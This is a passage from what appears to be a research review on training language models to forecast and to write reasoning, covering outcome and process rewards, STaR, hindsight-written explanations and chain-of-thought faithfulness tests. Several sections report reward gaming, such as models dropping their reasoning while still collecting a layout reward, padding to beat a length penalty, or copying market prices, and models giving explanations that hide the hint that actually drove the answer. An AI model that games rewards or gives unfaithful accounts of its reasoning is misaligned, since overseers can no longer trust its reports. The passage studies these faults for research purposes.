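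Training can also shift from (a) towards (c) without anyone showing the model an outcome. Xu et al. (2026) suggest in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewards based on a single realized outcome may encourage reasons that explain the result instead of reasons supported by the evidence available beforehand. The derivation gives this hypothesis some support, because the average over outcomes in J requires many different questions. If a model is trained on the same question repeatedly, o is the same each time, and the best response is to memorize o.

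Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once during reinforcement learning, because repetition had led to severe overfitting. If a model has memorized a question's outcome, the reasoning it writes before giving that outcome is a rationalization, even though the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Researchers could test whether repetition causes rationalization by training one model on many questions once each and another on a few questions many times. If it does, the second model should write increasingly confident reasons on its training questions without forecasting new events any better.

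## Rewarding accurate forecasts, in people and in models

A proper scoring rule favors better forecasting methods on average, but each event has only one outcome, which depends heavily on chance. A learner might pick out the signal over thousands of events, or might learn false patterns from the noise. Researchers have tried arrangement (a), which rewards only the forecast, with both people and language models. Whether the forecasts became more accurate and whether their explanations improved are separate questions.

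### Judging people by their results

Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, in which people answer only for their results, from process accountability, in which they have to justify how they worked, whatever the result. These correspond to outcome rewards and process rewards for models.

The evidence long seemed to favor holding people accountable for their process rather than their outcomes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reviews laboratory studies in which people who answered for outcomes stuck with failing investments, paid less attention and thought in less complex ways. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates reported the less complex thinking in a 1996 study where people judged the attitudes of others. They compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but gives no advice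 on how to get one.

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn from their results. The experimenters also chose tasks with known answers that a sensible procedure would usually find. Forecasters, by contrast, can learn from their results for months, and nobody knows the best procedure for forecasting.

### A ten-month tournament

Chang and colleagues ran their own experiment between August 2014 and June 2015, in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants, nearly all of them college graduates, could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They gave probabilities, wrote justifications and could revise both until the question resolved. Everyone first took a 90-minute course on techniques such as looking for base rates.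 The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three scoring systems.

The outcome group received Brier scores as questions resolved. The process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of the score rewarded habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and reading linked news stories. The other half came from about 11 trained forecasters, who rated how useful each written justification was and how well it applied the course. These raters could still revise their own forecasts after reading a justification, so they did not know the outcome. For the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

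| What counted | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often reading a justification changed a rater's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, twice the range of those quoted for models elsewhere. The outcome and hybrid groups beat the process group by 0.23 and 0.15 standard deviations, respectively. Among individuals, as opposed to group averages, the outcome group's advantage over the process group was only 0.018 points, and it was not significant when the researchers measured plain distance from the outcome. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on early questions, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones, as one would expect if they were learning from their results. Uneven dropout may have contributed, since 22% of the process group's solo forecasters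 left, compared with 14% of the outcome group's.

Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability, and found a larger difference of 0.49 standard deviations (Brier scores of 0.282 with it and 0.411 without). This evidence is weaker because the participants came from a separate recruitment drive, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they were randomly assigned to groups. Those without accountability also got no training or feedback. The lack of training probably mattered little, because outcome-accountable forecasters who had no training did as well as those who had it, but the lack of feedback could explain much of the difference.

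Critics of outcome accountability had warned that people would learn false lessons from chance events. Chang and colleagues accept this risk but argue that outcomes also teach lessons that existing guidelines miss. Their participants had good conditions for learning such lessons, with over a hundred questions that each had an unambiguous answer. The experiment therefore limits the earlier findings to situations where people can't learn from repeated results, rather than contradicting them.

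Justifications written for process scores persuaded more readers to revise their forecasts, but the average gain in accuracy per revision was about the same whichever group the writer belonged to. Readers still benefited overall, because 85% of revisions in all groups were improvements.

In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate. This should worry anyone designing process rewards, because a habit may be a poor sign of a careful forecaster when people adopt it for points rather than for its own sake. Chang and colleagues tested only one version of each system, so better guidelines might have reversed the result. They also didn't test whether any justification described what had actually led to the forecast.

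### Models became better forecasters

Turtel and colleagues' training on ranked pairs, which introduced Korda, used two models with 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. For each question, a model read summaries of recent news before writing its pair of traces. The researchers also trained a control copy of each model on the same pairs but picked the winners at random. Because the control learned from the same news and traces, any advantage over it had to come from the outcomes.

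Learning from outcomes improved the models' forecasts. On 2,300 later questions, the trained models had Brier scores of 0.200 (Phi-4) and 0.197 (DeepSeek-R1), compared with 0.214 and 0.212 for their controls. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.196.

What they taught is less clear. The share of very good forecasts, with a Brier score below 0.05 (within about 22 percentage points of the outcome), rose from 23.1% in the DeepSeek control to 32.8% in the trained model. The share of very bad forecasts, with a score above 0.5, also rose, from 7.6% to 8.5%. For Phi-4, the share of very good forecasts rose from 20.4% to 35.7%, and the share of very bad ones from 6.4% to 8.9%. A model would produce this pattern if it just moved its forecasts closer to 0 or 1, which ranking by distance from the outcome encourages.

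Such a shift would improve the scores of models that started out too cautious, even if their reasoning stayed the same. Turtel and colleagues describe their method as optimizing for reasoning that leads to accurate forecasts, but they measured only the forecasts. A useful additional control would have been to adjust the untrained model's forecasts with a fixed formula and check how much of the improvement that explained.

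Two later studies used proper scores as rewards. In one, Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with the Brier score as the reward, first on 10,000 real questions and later with 100,000 generated ones added. Before this training, the model scored 0.215 on 1,265 new questions. After the larger training run, combining seven forecasts per question gave it a score of 0.190, better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's o1. The researchers simulated a one-share bet on every question against the Polymarket price, and the model made $52 on stakes of $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. If the simulation is realistic, the model's forecasts contained some information that the market prices did not.

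*Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a program had generated from news articles, using the logarithmic score as the reward. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times larger scored 0.211 without this training. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original Qwen3-32B lowered its score only to 0.239.

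The gain is large partly because the model started from a poor score, since forecasting 50% for every question scores 0.25. Before training, the model's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 22 percentage points, and training reduced this gap to 10. Correcting a 22-point gap would by itself lower the Brier score by roughly 0.22², or 0.05, and possibly more, which is most of the model's 0.068 improvement. Much of what the model learned may therefore have been how confident to be. This is a real forecasting skill, but a model can learn it without better understanding why events happen.

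Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence that outcome rewards can improve more than the final number. They trained GLM-4.5-Air to search a dated news archive and forecast each event at several dates before it resolved. Its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, where giving every option the same probability scores 0.771. These scores are much higher than those above because many of the questions had more than two possible answers. The researchers then had one version of the model make forecasts from articles that another version had found. Both better evidence and better use of it contributed to the gain.

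This matters for premise 2, which holds that rewarding fit makes explanations that fit more common, however they were produced. The reward never scored the searches, yet training made them more useful. Better articles are a real improvement even if the model's written account of them is inaccurate, because the test doesn't rely on that account.

### When noise overwhelms the lesson

Training on outcomes doesn't always work. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, isolated the effect of noise using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model earned more reward the closer it came to the right answer. For a second copy, Levy treated the right answer as a probability and drew the target at random, so an answer of 60 gave a target of 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. This imitates a forecaster who should say 60% but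 sees only whether the event happened. A third copy earned rewards only for the layout of its responses.

The first copy solved about 75% of the problems and the third about 67.5%. After 512 examples, the copies with random targets averaged about 65%, so the noisy rewards worked no better than rewards that gave no information about the answers. In a related experiment on real events, Levy's models ended up forecasting 50% for every question.

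Training worked when Levy replaced the outcomes with current Polymarket prices. Small models' forecasts were then closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were. A price of 60 cents is a far less noisy target than a yes-or-no outcome. But a model rewarded for matching market prices also learns the market's mistakes, and its explanations only have to lead to the market price.

In October 2026, Levy added a note that these experiments had divided rewards by their standard deviation and that this weakens the results based on outcomes. That division usually causes overconfidence, so it may not explain why the models' forecasts moved to 50%. Models can learn to forecast from outcomes, but they may need a great many examples. Levy used fewer than a thousand in the mathematics experiment, while Turtel and colleagues used around ten thousand questions.

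### The reasoning did not reliably improve

The reinforcement learning study by Turtel and colleagues shows that accuracy and readable reasoning do not always improve together. With the standard method, which divides rewards by their spread, 39.3% of forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model described the chance as "almost zero" and then forecast exactly zero. Removing the division reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some reasoning traces switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or trailed off into fragments.

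The researchers responded by adding a separate scorer that deducted reward for foreign-language passages, gibberish and missing explanations, and could add some for the quality of an explanation. These problems became less common, although some broken phrases remained. The added reward is an example of arrangement (d), because it depends on how the explanation looks. The final model's more readable traces therefore don't show that rewarding forecasts alone keeps reasoning readable. The earlier traces may still have been useful, since a model may be able to use text that people can't follow.

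Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, gave models descriptions of two research ideas and asked which had achieved the better result on a particular test. They built 11,488 such pairs from public leaderboards and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both when it was listed first and when it was listed second, so guessing succeeds about 25% of the time. The untrained Qwen3-8B model did no better than guessing, and GPT-5 reached 61.1%.

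Mule and colleagues then trained several versions of Qwen3-8B. Some learned only to name the winner, while others wrote a trace first and earned rewards for the right answer and for the layout. The table gives their accuracy on the main test and on a test set from another research group. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO.

| Training | Reasoning by the end | Main test | Other group's test |
|---|---|---|---|
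| Labeled answers only | None | 77.1% | 63.4% |
| Rewards from the start (DAPO) | Vanished, then repetitive | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Example reasoning, then rewards (DAPO) | Coherent | 71.4% | 61.8% |
| Example reasoning, then rewards (Dr. GRPO) | Short and superficial | 71.4% | 67.5% |

In the second row, the model stopped writing any reasoning partway through training but still received its layout reward. When the researchers penalized responses under 600 characters, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. In the last row, the traces shrank to remarks like "one idea is more recent", though the descriptions contained no dates.

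The model with coherent traces and the one with superficial traces were equally accurate on the main test, and the superficial one did better on the other group's test. If coherent reasoning had contributed much to accuracy, the model with coherent traces should have done better. The comparison is limited, however, because Mule and colleagues inspected the traces without reporting how many were poor, and the two models also differed in how the training used their rewards. The leaderboard results were also public, so Qwen3-8B's earlier training data may have included some of them.

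The coherent traces also call for caution, because the model learned their style of argument from papers whose writers already knew which method had won when they explained why. "It is more recent" is a poor reason, but it may have been the model's actual basis for choosing. Most of the trained models did favor newer ideas on the easiest pairs, and they may have recognized newer techniques without seeing a date. Mule and colleagues did not run the experiments needed to test which traces were faithful.

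Asking for a better explanation doesn't necessarily improve the forecast either. Chi and colleagues tested models without this kind of training on questions whose answers the models should not have known. With access to dated news, the models picked the right answer 68.8% of the time. When they also had to build a graph of causes, accuracy was 64.4%, and the graphs included only 9.8% of the developments that proved most important. With unrestricted access to the live web, which already contained the answers, accuracy rose to 88.8%, but the graphs still included only 10.5% of those developments. Models could get many more answers right without explaining the causes much better. However, the rules for matching graphs to developments were strict, and the list of important developments was itself drawn up in hindsight.

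### Rewarding the research instead of the outcome

If outcomes are noisy and rewarding them does little to improve reasoning, a developer might reward good research habits directly. Chai and colleagues tried this with the rubric described earlier, whose judge doesn't know the outcome. They first gave a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model a notebook tool for summarizing its evidence and current probabilities before discarding the raw search results. Next they trained it to imitate examples that a second model had checked for invented facts. Finally, they used the rubric to train it on 680 questions that were still open during training, so no outcome could leak.

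They tested each stage on 126 Polymarket questions from late August and early September 2026. The notebook alone improved the Brier score from 0.221 to 0.193, and imitation improved it to 0.162. Training on the rubric brought it to 0.147 with one reinforcement learning method and 0.160 with another, so the rubric accounts for a small part of the total gain on these questions. On 229 questions from another benchmark, the rubric helped more with the first method, improving the score from 0.192 to 0.151.

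Rubric training also failed in one case. Without the notebook or the imitation stage, the first method reduced the share of correct predictions from 69.8% to 65.1%, while the second raised it to 73.8%. More importantly, Chai and colleagues did not train a matching model on outcomes, so their results can't show that the rubric is the better reward.

They do offer a theoretical argument for it. Let V be the expected final reward given everything the model has done so far. If each stretch of research is scored by how much it changes V, training moves the model in the same direction on average as an outcome reward would, but without the noise from whatever happens later. A stretch that raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.6 would earn 0.1, whether or not the event later happened. The proof holds only if the rubric's points match these changes in V, or come close. The actual rubric gives points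 for habits like checking sources and considering rival scenarios, and nobody has shown that a point for either corresponds to a fixed gain in accuracy. Chang and colleagues also based their process score on habits that had correlated with accuracy, and people scored on it forecast less accurately than people scored on accuracy alone.

Individual runs do show useful reasoning. In one, the trained model gave a 98% chance that Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a particular week, because it had found a recent high of $189.33. It then noticed that the rules counted only prices after the market had opened, and found a betting price that favored "no". It lowered its forecast in steps to 45%, and the event did not happen. The written reason fits the timing of the change, so it is more credible than a reason attached to a single final number. But it doesn't show how much of the change came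 from the rules and how much from the betting price.

Training on the rubric also made the reasoning 16% to 26% longer. The model may be reasoning more carefully, or it may have learned to write what the judge scores highly. The rubric includes an instruction not to reward length, but the judge may still do so to some extent.

### AI forecasters against people in late 2026

On the same 126 questions, the Polymarket price at the submission deadline had a Brier score of 0.134. The best model from Chai and colleagues scored 0.147, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.153 and GPT-5.5 0.205. In the 2025 reinforcement learning study, the market scored 0.151 and the best trained model 0.190. The market's lead was 0.039 in the earlier comparison and 0.013 in the later one. The smaller lead is only a rough sign of progress, because the two sets of questions differ and the later one consists of events due to resolve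 within days.

These figures don't show that people still forecast better than the best AI systems. The comparison leaves out the strongest models of late 2026 and uses GPT-5.5 at a medium reasoning setting. A market price also combines the judgments of many traders, some of whom may use AI, and is harder to beat than most individuals. With only 126 questions, a lead of 0.013 could easily be due to chance.

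The models' scores aren't independent of the market either, because a model can find betting prices while it searches. One model initially gave a 4% chance that a character would say "leprechaun" in a television episode. It then found that a main character was half-leprechaun and that "yes" had a high price on Polymarket, and it raised its forecast to 95%. The model cited the price in its trace. A reward for accuracy alone would have been just as high if the model had copied the price and given only the plot as its reason.

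## Explanations written with the answer in view

Written-out reasoning is scarcer than answers, so developers often have a model write it. In arrangement (c), the writer sees the answer before writing the reasoning, and a model then learns to produce the same reasoning from the question alone. This is literally training on rationalizations, yet it has made some models more accurate, and there is a mathematical argument for it.

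### STaR

The best-known early version comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, in repeated rounds:

1. The model reads a few worked examples and a question, then writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program keeps the reasoning if the answer is right.
3. If the answer is wrong, the program marks the right answer in the question and the model tries again. The program keeps the new reasoning if it ends in the marked answer.
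4. The program removes the mark from the training data, as if the model had needed no help.
5. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on all of this reasoning and use it for the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 "rationalization". In one of their worked examples, the question is where people put grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The explanation given is that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense. Nearly the same explanation would have fit "fruit basket" if that had been marked as correct.

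The hints helped. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the model reached 72.5% with step 3 and 68.8% without it, while a model trained to answer without any reasoning reached 60.0%. On two-digit addition, one round with hints raised accuracy from under 1% to 32%. On grade-school word problems, the model scored 10.7% with step 3 and 10.1% without it, but hinted reasoning covered only 0.5% of the training problems, so it could hardly have made much difference.

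Zelikman and colleagues also tried to get more training data without hints, by making the model's attempts more varied. This produced more right answers reached through wrong reasoning, and the models trained on the data were worse. So reasoning written without a hint can also be poor training material if it reaches the right answer by luck.

Some of the reasoning was bad even when the answer was right. When asked where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran home, a model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and that the answer was therefore a tree. In a variant that left some hints in the training data, a model argued that a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France could be at an airport, but then chose the marked answer, "train station". It had apparently learned to copy the marked answer regardless of what its reasoning supported.

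Twenty online raters preferred the explanations the model wrote after training to those it wrote before. The raters saw the correct answer and judged how well each explanation justified it, so their preference is evidence that the later explanations were more plausible. Nobody measured whether the explanations had influenced the answers.

### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, set out the mathematical case for learning from a known answer. The training data contains the question x and the answer y, but not the trace z that connects them. The chance that the model answers correctly is a sum over all the traces it might write:

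p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z).

By Bayes' theorem, once the answer is known, the traces have the distribution

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) p(y | x, z) / p(y | x).

Statisticians call this the posterior. A trace is common in it if the model would readily write that trace without the answer and would then be likely to answer correctly. Differentiating log p(y | x) gives

∇log p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x, y) [∇log p(z | x) + ∇log p(y | x, z)].

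So training a model to imitate traces from the posterior, each followed by the right answer, moves its weights in the direction that raises the log-likelihood of right answers fastest.

A program can draw from the posterior without giving the model the answer as a hint, by keeping only the traces that end correctly, as in the first two steps of STaR. Ideal training data for arrangement (c) would therefore be the same as filtered data from arrangement (a). Using a hint is faster, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand to produce one usable trace, while a model given the answer may produce one on its first try.

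*Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) proves a condition under which posterior traces are at least as good, on average, as the model's ordinary ones. Let S be any score for a trace's usefulness and L the chance of a right answer after it. Then

average S under the posterior = average S under p(z | x) + Cov(L, S) / average L,

where the covariance and the average of L are also taken under p(z | x). The posterior is no worse as long as useful traces don't lead to right answers less often than useless ones.

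### Correcting for the hint

A model asked to justify a known answer writes whatever explanations it tends to give in response to such a request. Their distribution, q(z | x, y), differs from the posterior. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and only two kinds of trace lead to the right answer. One derives it by adding 17 × 20 = 340 to 17 × 4 = 68. The other asserts that the answer is clearly 408. The assertion may be easier to write for a model that has seen the answer, but a model that hasn't would rarely write it, because it would first have to guess the number.

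Importance weighting corrects for this. It divides how often a trace should appear by how often the hinted writer produced it.

| | Derivation | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing it without the answer | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Chance that the right answer follows | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Product of the two | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Share of the hinted writer's traces | 20% | 80% |
| Weight per trace (product ÷ share) | 0.09 | 0.00125 |
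| Share after reweighting | 95% | 5% |

Each derivation now counts 72 times as much as each assertion. Without the correction, four-fifths of a model's training data would be assertions.

The result depends on the first row. If the model would assert "408" without help 2% of the time, assertions would still make up 53% of the reweighted data. If the model would give the answer after any trace, the posterior is p(z | x), so the reweighted data contains whatever traces the model usually writes, relevant or not. Reweighting removes the effect of the hint but does not affect premise 3, because a trace can survive reweighting without having produced the answer.

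Without the correction, training can teach a forecasting model to write overconfident explanations. For the parliament with a 70% chance of passing its budget, a hinted writer presents whichever result occurred as inevitable. A model that sees only the question can at best imitate the mixture, writing a confident case for passage seven times in ten and a confident case for failure the other three. A reader couldn't learn from any single trace that the chance is 70%. Using the true posterior avoids this problem. If the model's overall forecast is already right, averaging p(z | x, y) over the possible outcomes gives exactly p(z | x), so on average training doesn't change the model's traces.

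Importance weighting is harder in practice than in the table. When Phan and colleagues used these weights to train a model and a hinted writer together, the traces sometimes shrank to nothing. A trace's weight is the product of one factor per word, and most factors are slightly below 1, so longer traces tend to get smaller weights. If every factor were 0.95, a ten-word trace would get about 100 times the weight of a hundred-word trace.

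Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the hinted writer learned to write as if it had no hint and end with the right answer, whether or not its reasoning led there. In one run, the hint changed the writer's word probabilities by a total of 0.61 nats (a unit of information) before the final answer and 42.5 nats within it.

Phan and colleagues therefore used hints only as a fallback. Their method, TRICE, stores one reasoning trace per question, and the first may come from a model that was shown the answer. The model then keeps attempting the question without seeing the answer, and each attempt that gets it right replaces the stored trace. On grade-school mathematics, TRICE scored 74.7%, compared with 53.5% for STaR. A method that samples four unhinted attempts at a time and trains on the correct ones scored 77.9%, but it did worse than TRICE on a broader set of tasks. Phan and colleagues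 attribute STaR's low score to repeated training on the same few traces, so hints may have had little to do with it.

The weights worked better in robotics. Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, started from recordings of robots acting correctly. A model that was given each action wrote several explanations for it, each mentioning different things, such as a plan, the visible objects or the next movement. The researchers picked one explanation at random, with probability proportional to its importance weight, and trained the robot's model on it. Robot arms succeeded 28% more often than with a model that reasoned about all of these things every time. Part of the gain may come from leaving out distractions, because the comparison didn't include equally short explanations picked without the weights.

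In *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025), the model writes an explanation without seeing the answer. Training then reinforces the words to which the same model would assign a higher probability if it could see the answer. This avoids training on explanations written with the answer in view, but it still relies on the model's probabilities given the answer to determine which words belong in a good explanation.

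### Rewarding a trace for making the answer likely

A trace can also earn reward for making the reference answer more probable, as in *Native Reasoning Models*. The model writes the trace without seeing that answer, so this is arrangement (a). The reward combines the probabilities of the answer's words, and the formula affects how much a hard word counts. Suppose a four-word answer has three easy words at 0.99 and a hard one at 0.01. A trace that raises the hard word to 0.5 increases the ordinary average only from 0.75 to 0.87, but increases the geometric mean from 0.31 to 0.83. With the ordinary average, a nearly empty trace scores well on the easy words alone, and in experiments this could lead models to stop reasoning.

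The method also subtracts the score of an empty trace and sets negative results to zero. A trace that doesn't change the answer's probability therefore scores zero. This partly addresses premise 3, but a trace that just states the answer still scores well.

The same kind of reward can train a writer that sees the answer. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a "teacher" model that receives both a problem and its solution. They rewarded its explanations when a second model, the student, then found the solution likely. On its own, this reward would favor repeating the solution, so they subtracted a penalty:

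reward = log-probability of the solution for the student − λ × divergence,

where the divergence measures how much the teacher's word choices differ from what the student would expect from the problem and the explanation so far. With λ = 1 and plain sums over words, a perfect teacher would write exactly the student's posterior traces. The actual reward mixes averages with worst cases, so one bad leap in a long explanation still costs the teacher something, and the match to the posterior is only approximate.

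Students with 7 billion parameters trained on these explanations averaged 49.5% on three mathematics and science tests, compared with 46.6% for students trained on edited traces from much larger models. On one of the tests, the difference was a single problem out of 30. Cetin and colleagues measured how well students solved problems, but an explanation may teach a method well even if its writer never used that method.

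### Measuring dependence on the answer

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, developed three measures of how strongly an answer-shown explanation depends on the answer. They call this dependence anchoring. With x for the question, y for the answer and z for the trace, the measures are:

- Lexical anchoring = Σ r(w) × min(count of w in z, count of w in y) / Σ r(w) × (count of w in y). The sums cover the answer's content words that aren't in the question, and r(w) is larger for rarer words. This is the share of the answer's distinctive vocabulary that turns up in the trace.
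- Trajectory anchoring = the average over the trace of H(next word | x, trace so far) − H(next word | x, y, trace so far), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If four next words are equally likely without the answer and two with it, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, and that position contributes 1 bit.
- Probabilistic anchoring = [ℓ(y | x, z) − ℓ(y | x)] / −ℓ(y | x), limited to between 0 and 1, where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's words. This is the share of the answer's surprise that the trace removes.

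A good derivation makes its conclusion predictable, so a high score on the last measure isn't bad in itself. But Peng and colleagues argue that an unusually high score suggests the trace just encodes the answer.

They took open-ended requests from a public chatbot-comparison site, paired each with a model-written answer, and had Qwen3-4B write the missing reasoning. Some prompts told it to reason step by step without revealing the answer until the end. In the table of results, 0 is roughly the model's score when it actually can't see the answer.

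| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect question and answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Don't reveal it (stronger wording) | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the visible overlap but increased trajectory anchoring by up to 10.9%. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a white bear after being told not to. On their account, a model has to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it.

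The evidence for that account is thin. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the increase was only 1.6%. An earlier version of the measure had also shown an increase, but it largely disappeared when the researchers recalibrated the measure. Trajectory anchoring can also rise because the text has become harder to predict without the answer, which evasive writing might well cause. The results do show that the instruction failed to make the traces independent of the answer, just as telling a judge to ignore an outcome often fails.

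Having the model write a skeleton of its reasoning first worked better. The skeleton is a series of labeled steps, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, each described without values ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). The model then writes the full trace from the skeleton. All three scores fell, even though the model could see the answer throughout.

Skeleton-guided traces were also better training data than ordinary answer-shown traces. On a test of open-ended requests, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on 100,000 requests with ordinary traces, 56.3 with skeleton-guided ones, and 59.5 when the model writing the skeleton-guided traces had been trained in that format. On a 2025 mathematics competition, however, its score fell from 70.0% before this training to 33.3% with ordinary traces and 44.2% with the best skeleton-guided ones.

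Peng and colleagues attribute much of the damage to traces that are confident and direct because the writer already knew the answer. But the training data also contained little competition mathematics, and they didn't report a competition score for a model trained on traces written without the answer. They did make that comparison for open-ended requests, using a smaller data set. Models trained on answer-free traces scored 45.2, only slightly above the 44.0 for models trained on ordinary answer-shown traces. Models trained on skeleton-guided traces scored 48.2. None of these experiments measured whether the trained models' own traces influenced their answers.

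Simon, Eble and Radons (2026), in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, propose a related method for mathematical proofs but have not yet tested it. One model learns to extract a plan from a finished proof, to predict such a plan from the problem alone, and to write a proof from a plan. Because a plan might show hindsight bias, the prompts tell the model to avoid it. An optional check looks more promising. The model repeatedly attempts the problem with each candidate plan but without the original proof, and the researchers keep the plan that leads to the most valid proofs. This would remove plans that only sound clever in hindsight, though a very detailed plan could pass by containing most of the proof.

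### Lessons from lucky and unlucky runs

A model can also write explanations for its own later use. Some AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) record a lesson after each task and reread their lessons before the next one. The agent stores these lessons as text and the model's weights don't change, so this is not training. But the model, like the writer in arrangement (c), already knows the result it is explaining.

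In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether such lessons turn chance outcomes into advice. The study used 256 invented situations, each with a routine task and two tools, one clearly more reliable. In a typical log, one tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and the experimenter chose whether it succeeded or failed. A model then wrote a lesson about the run. A fresh session of the same model read the log, the last result and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run.

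Across 11 models, when the better tool had failed by chance, readers who saw the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. Readers who knew about the failure but saw an irrelevant note instead of the lesson did so in 0.4% of cases. The lesson contained no evidence beyond what was in the log and the last result.

Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in half of the logs, which included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the other half. Without that statement, a reader might reasonably have suspected that the tool was still broken.

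Lucky successes had no matching effect. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, readers chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. Outcome bias alone would change choices in both directions. Nakayashiki suggests that the difference may come from the instructions, which were adapted from an existing agent memory system. After a failure, they require the writer to consider why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. When the worse tool succeeds, the log contains reasons not to use it again.

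One lesson by Qwen 3.8 Max advised switching to the other backup tool whenever the first one fails. That advice is sensible within a single run, but the reader applied it to a new run and started with the worse tool. Qwen chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after such lessons, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. A lesson by Opus noted that about one run in eight was expected to fail and that the choice had been sound.

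Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writer's instructions. Asking it to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, with an explicit option to say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4, whose rate stayed between 15% and 19%. All the failures in the study were uninformative, so these instructions might also make a model less likely to learn that a tool has really stopped working.

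## Rewarding correct answers and the faithfulness of stated reasoning

In arrangement (a), a model has no outside conclusion to justify, but it may still settle on an answer early and fill the rest of its trace with reasons for it. If premise 3 is right, an outcome reward does nothing to discourage this. Researchers can best test the premise on mathematics, puzzles and multiple-choice questions, because a program can check each answer and they can change one detail of a question and ask it again.

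Their tests look for two faults. A trace is unused if the model would have given the same answer without it, and misleading if it gives a reader a false idea of why the model gave that answer. A row of dots before the answer may be unused without being misleading. A post-hoc rationalization has both faults. A trace can also lead to the answer and still be misleading if it leaves out whatever biased it toward that answer.

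### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B, or worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models often switched to the suggested option and gave other reasons for choosing it. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported a suggested answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

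Asking a model the same question with and without a hint improves on the stockings study by Nisbett and Wilson, which couldn't identify which shoppers had been influenced by position. The model has no memory of its first answer, so researchers can see which answers changed when they added the hint. A few would have changed anyway because a model's output is partly random, but researchers can estimate how many by repeating the runs.

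The test covers only influences that someone thought to plant. It also can't show whether the rest of the trace affected the answer. The hint may have supplied the answer directly, or it may have led the model to write an argument for B that then determined its choice. In both cases the answer changes and the trace doesn't mention the hint.

### Cutting the trace or changing a step

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces short and made the model answer immediately, as Yu and colleagues later did. They found that models depended on their traces much more for some tasks than for others, and larger models depended on them less for most tasks. This test detects unused traces but not misleading ones, because a model may follow its trace closely even when the trace omits the real reason.

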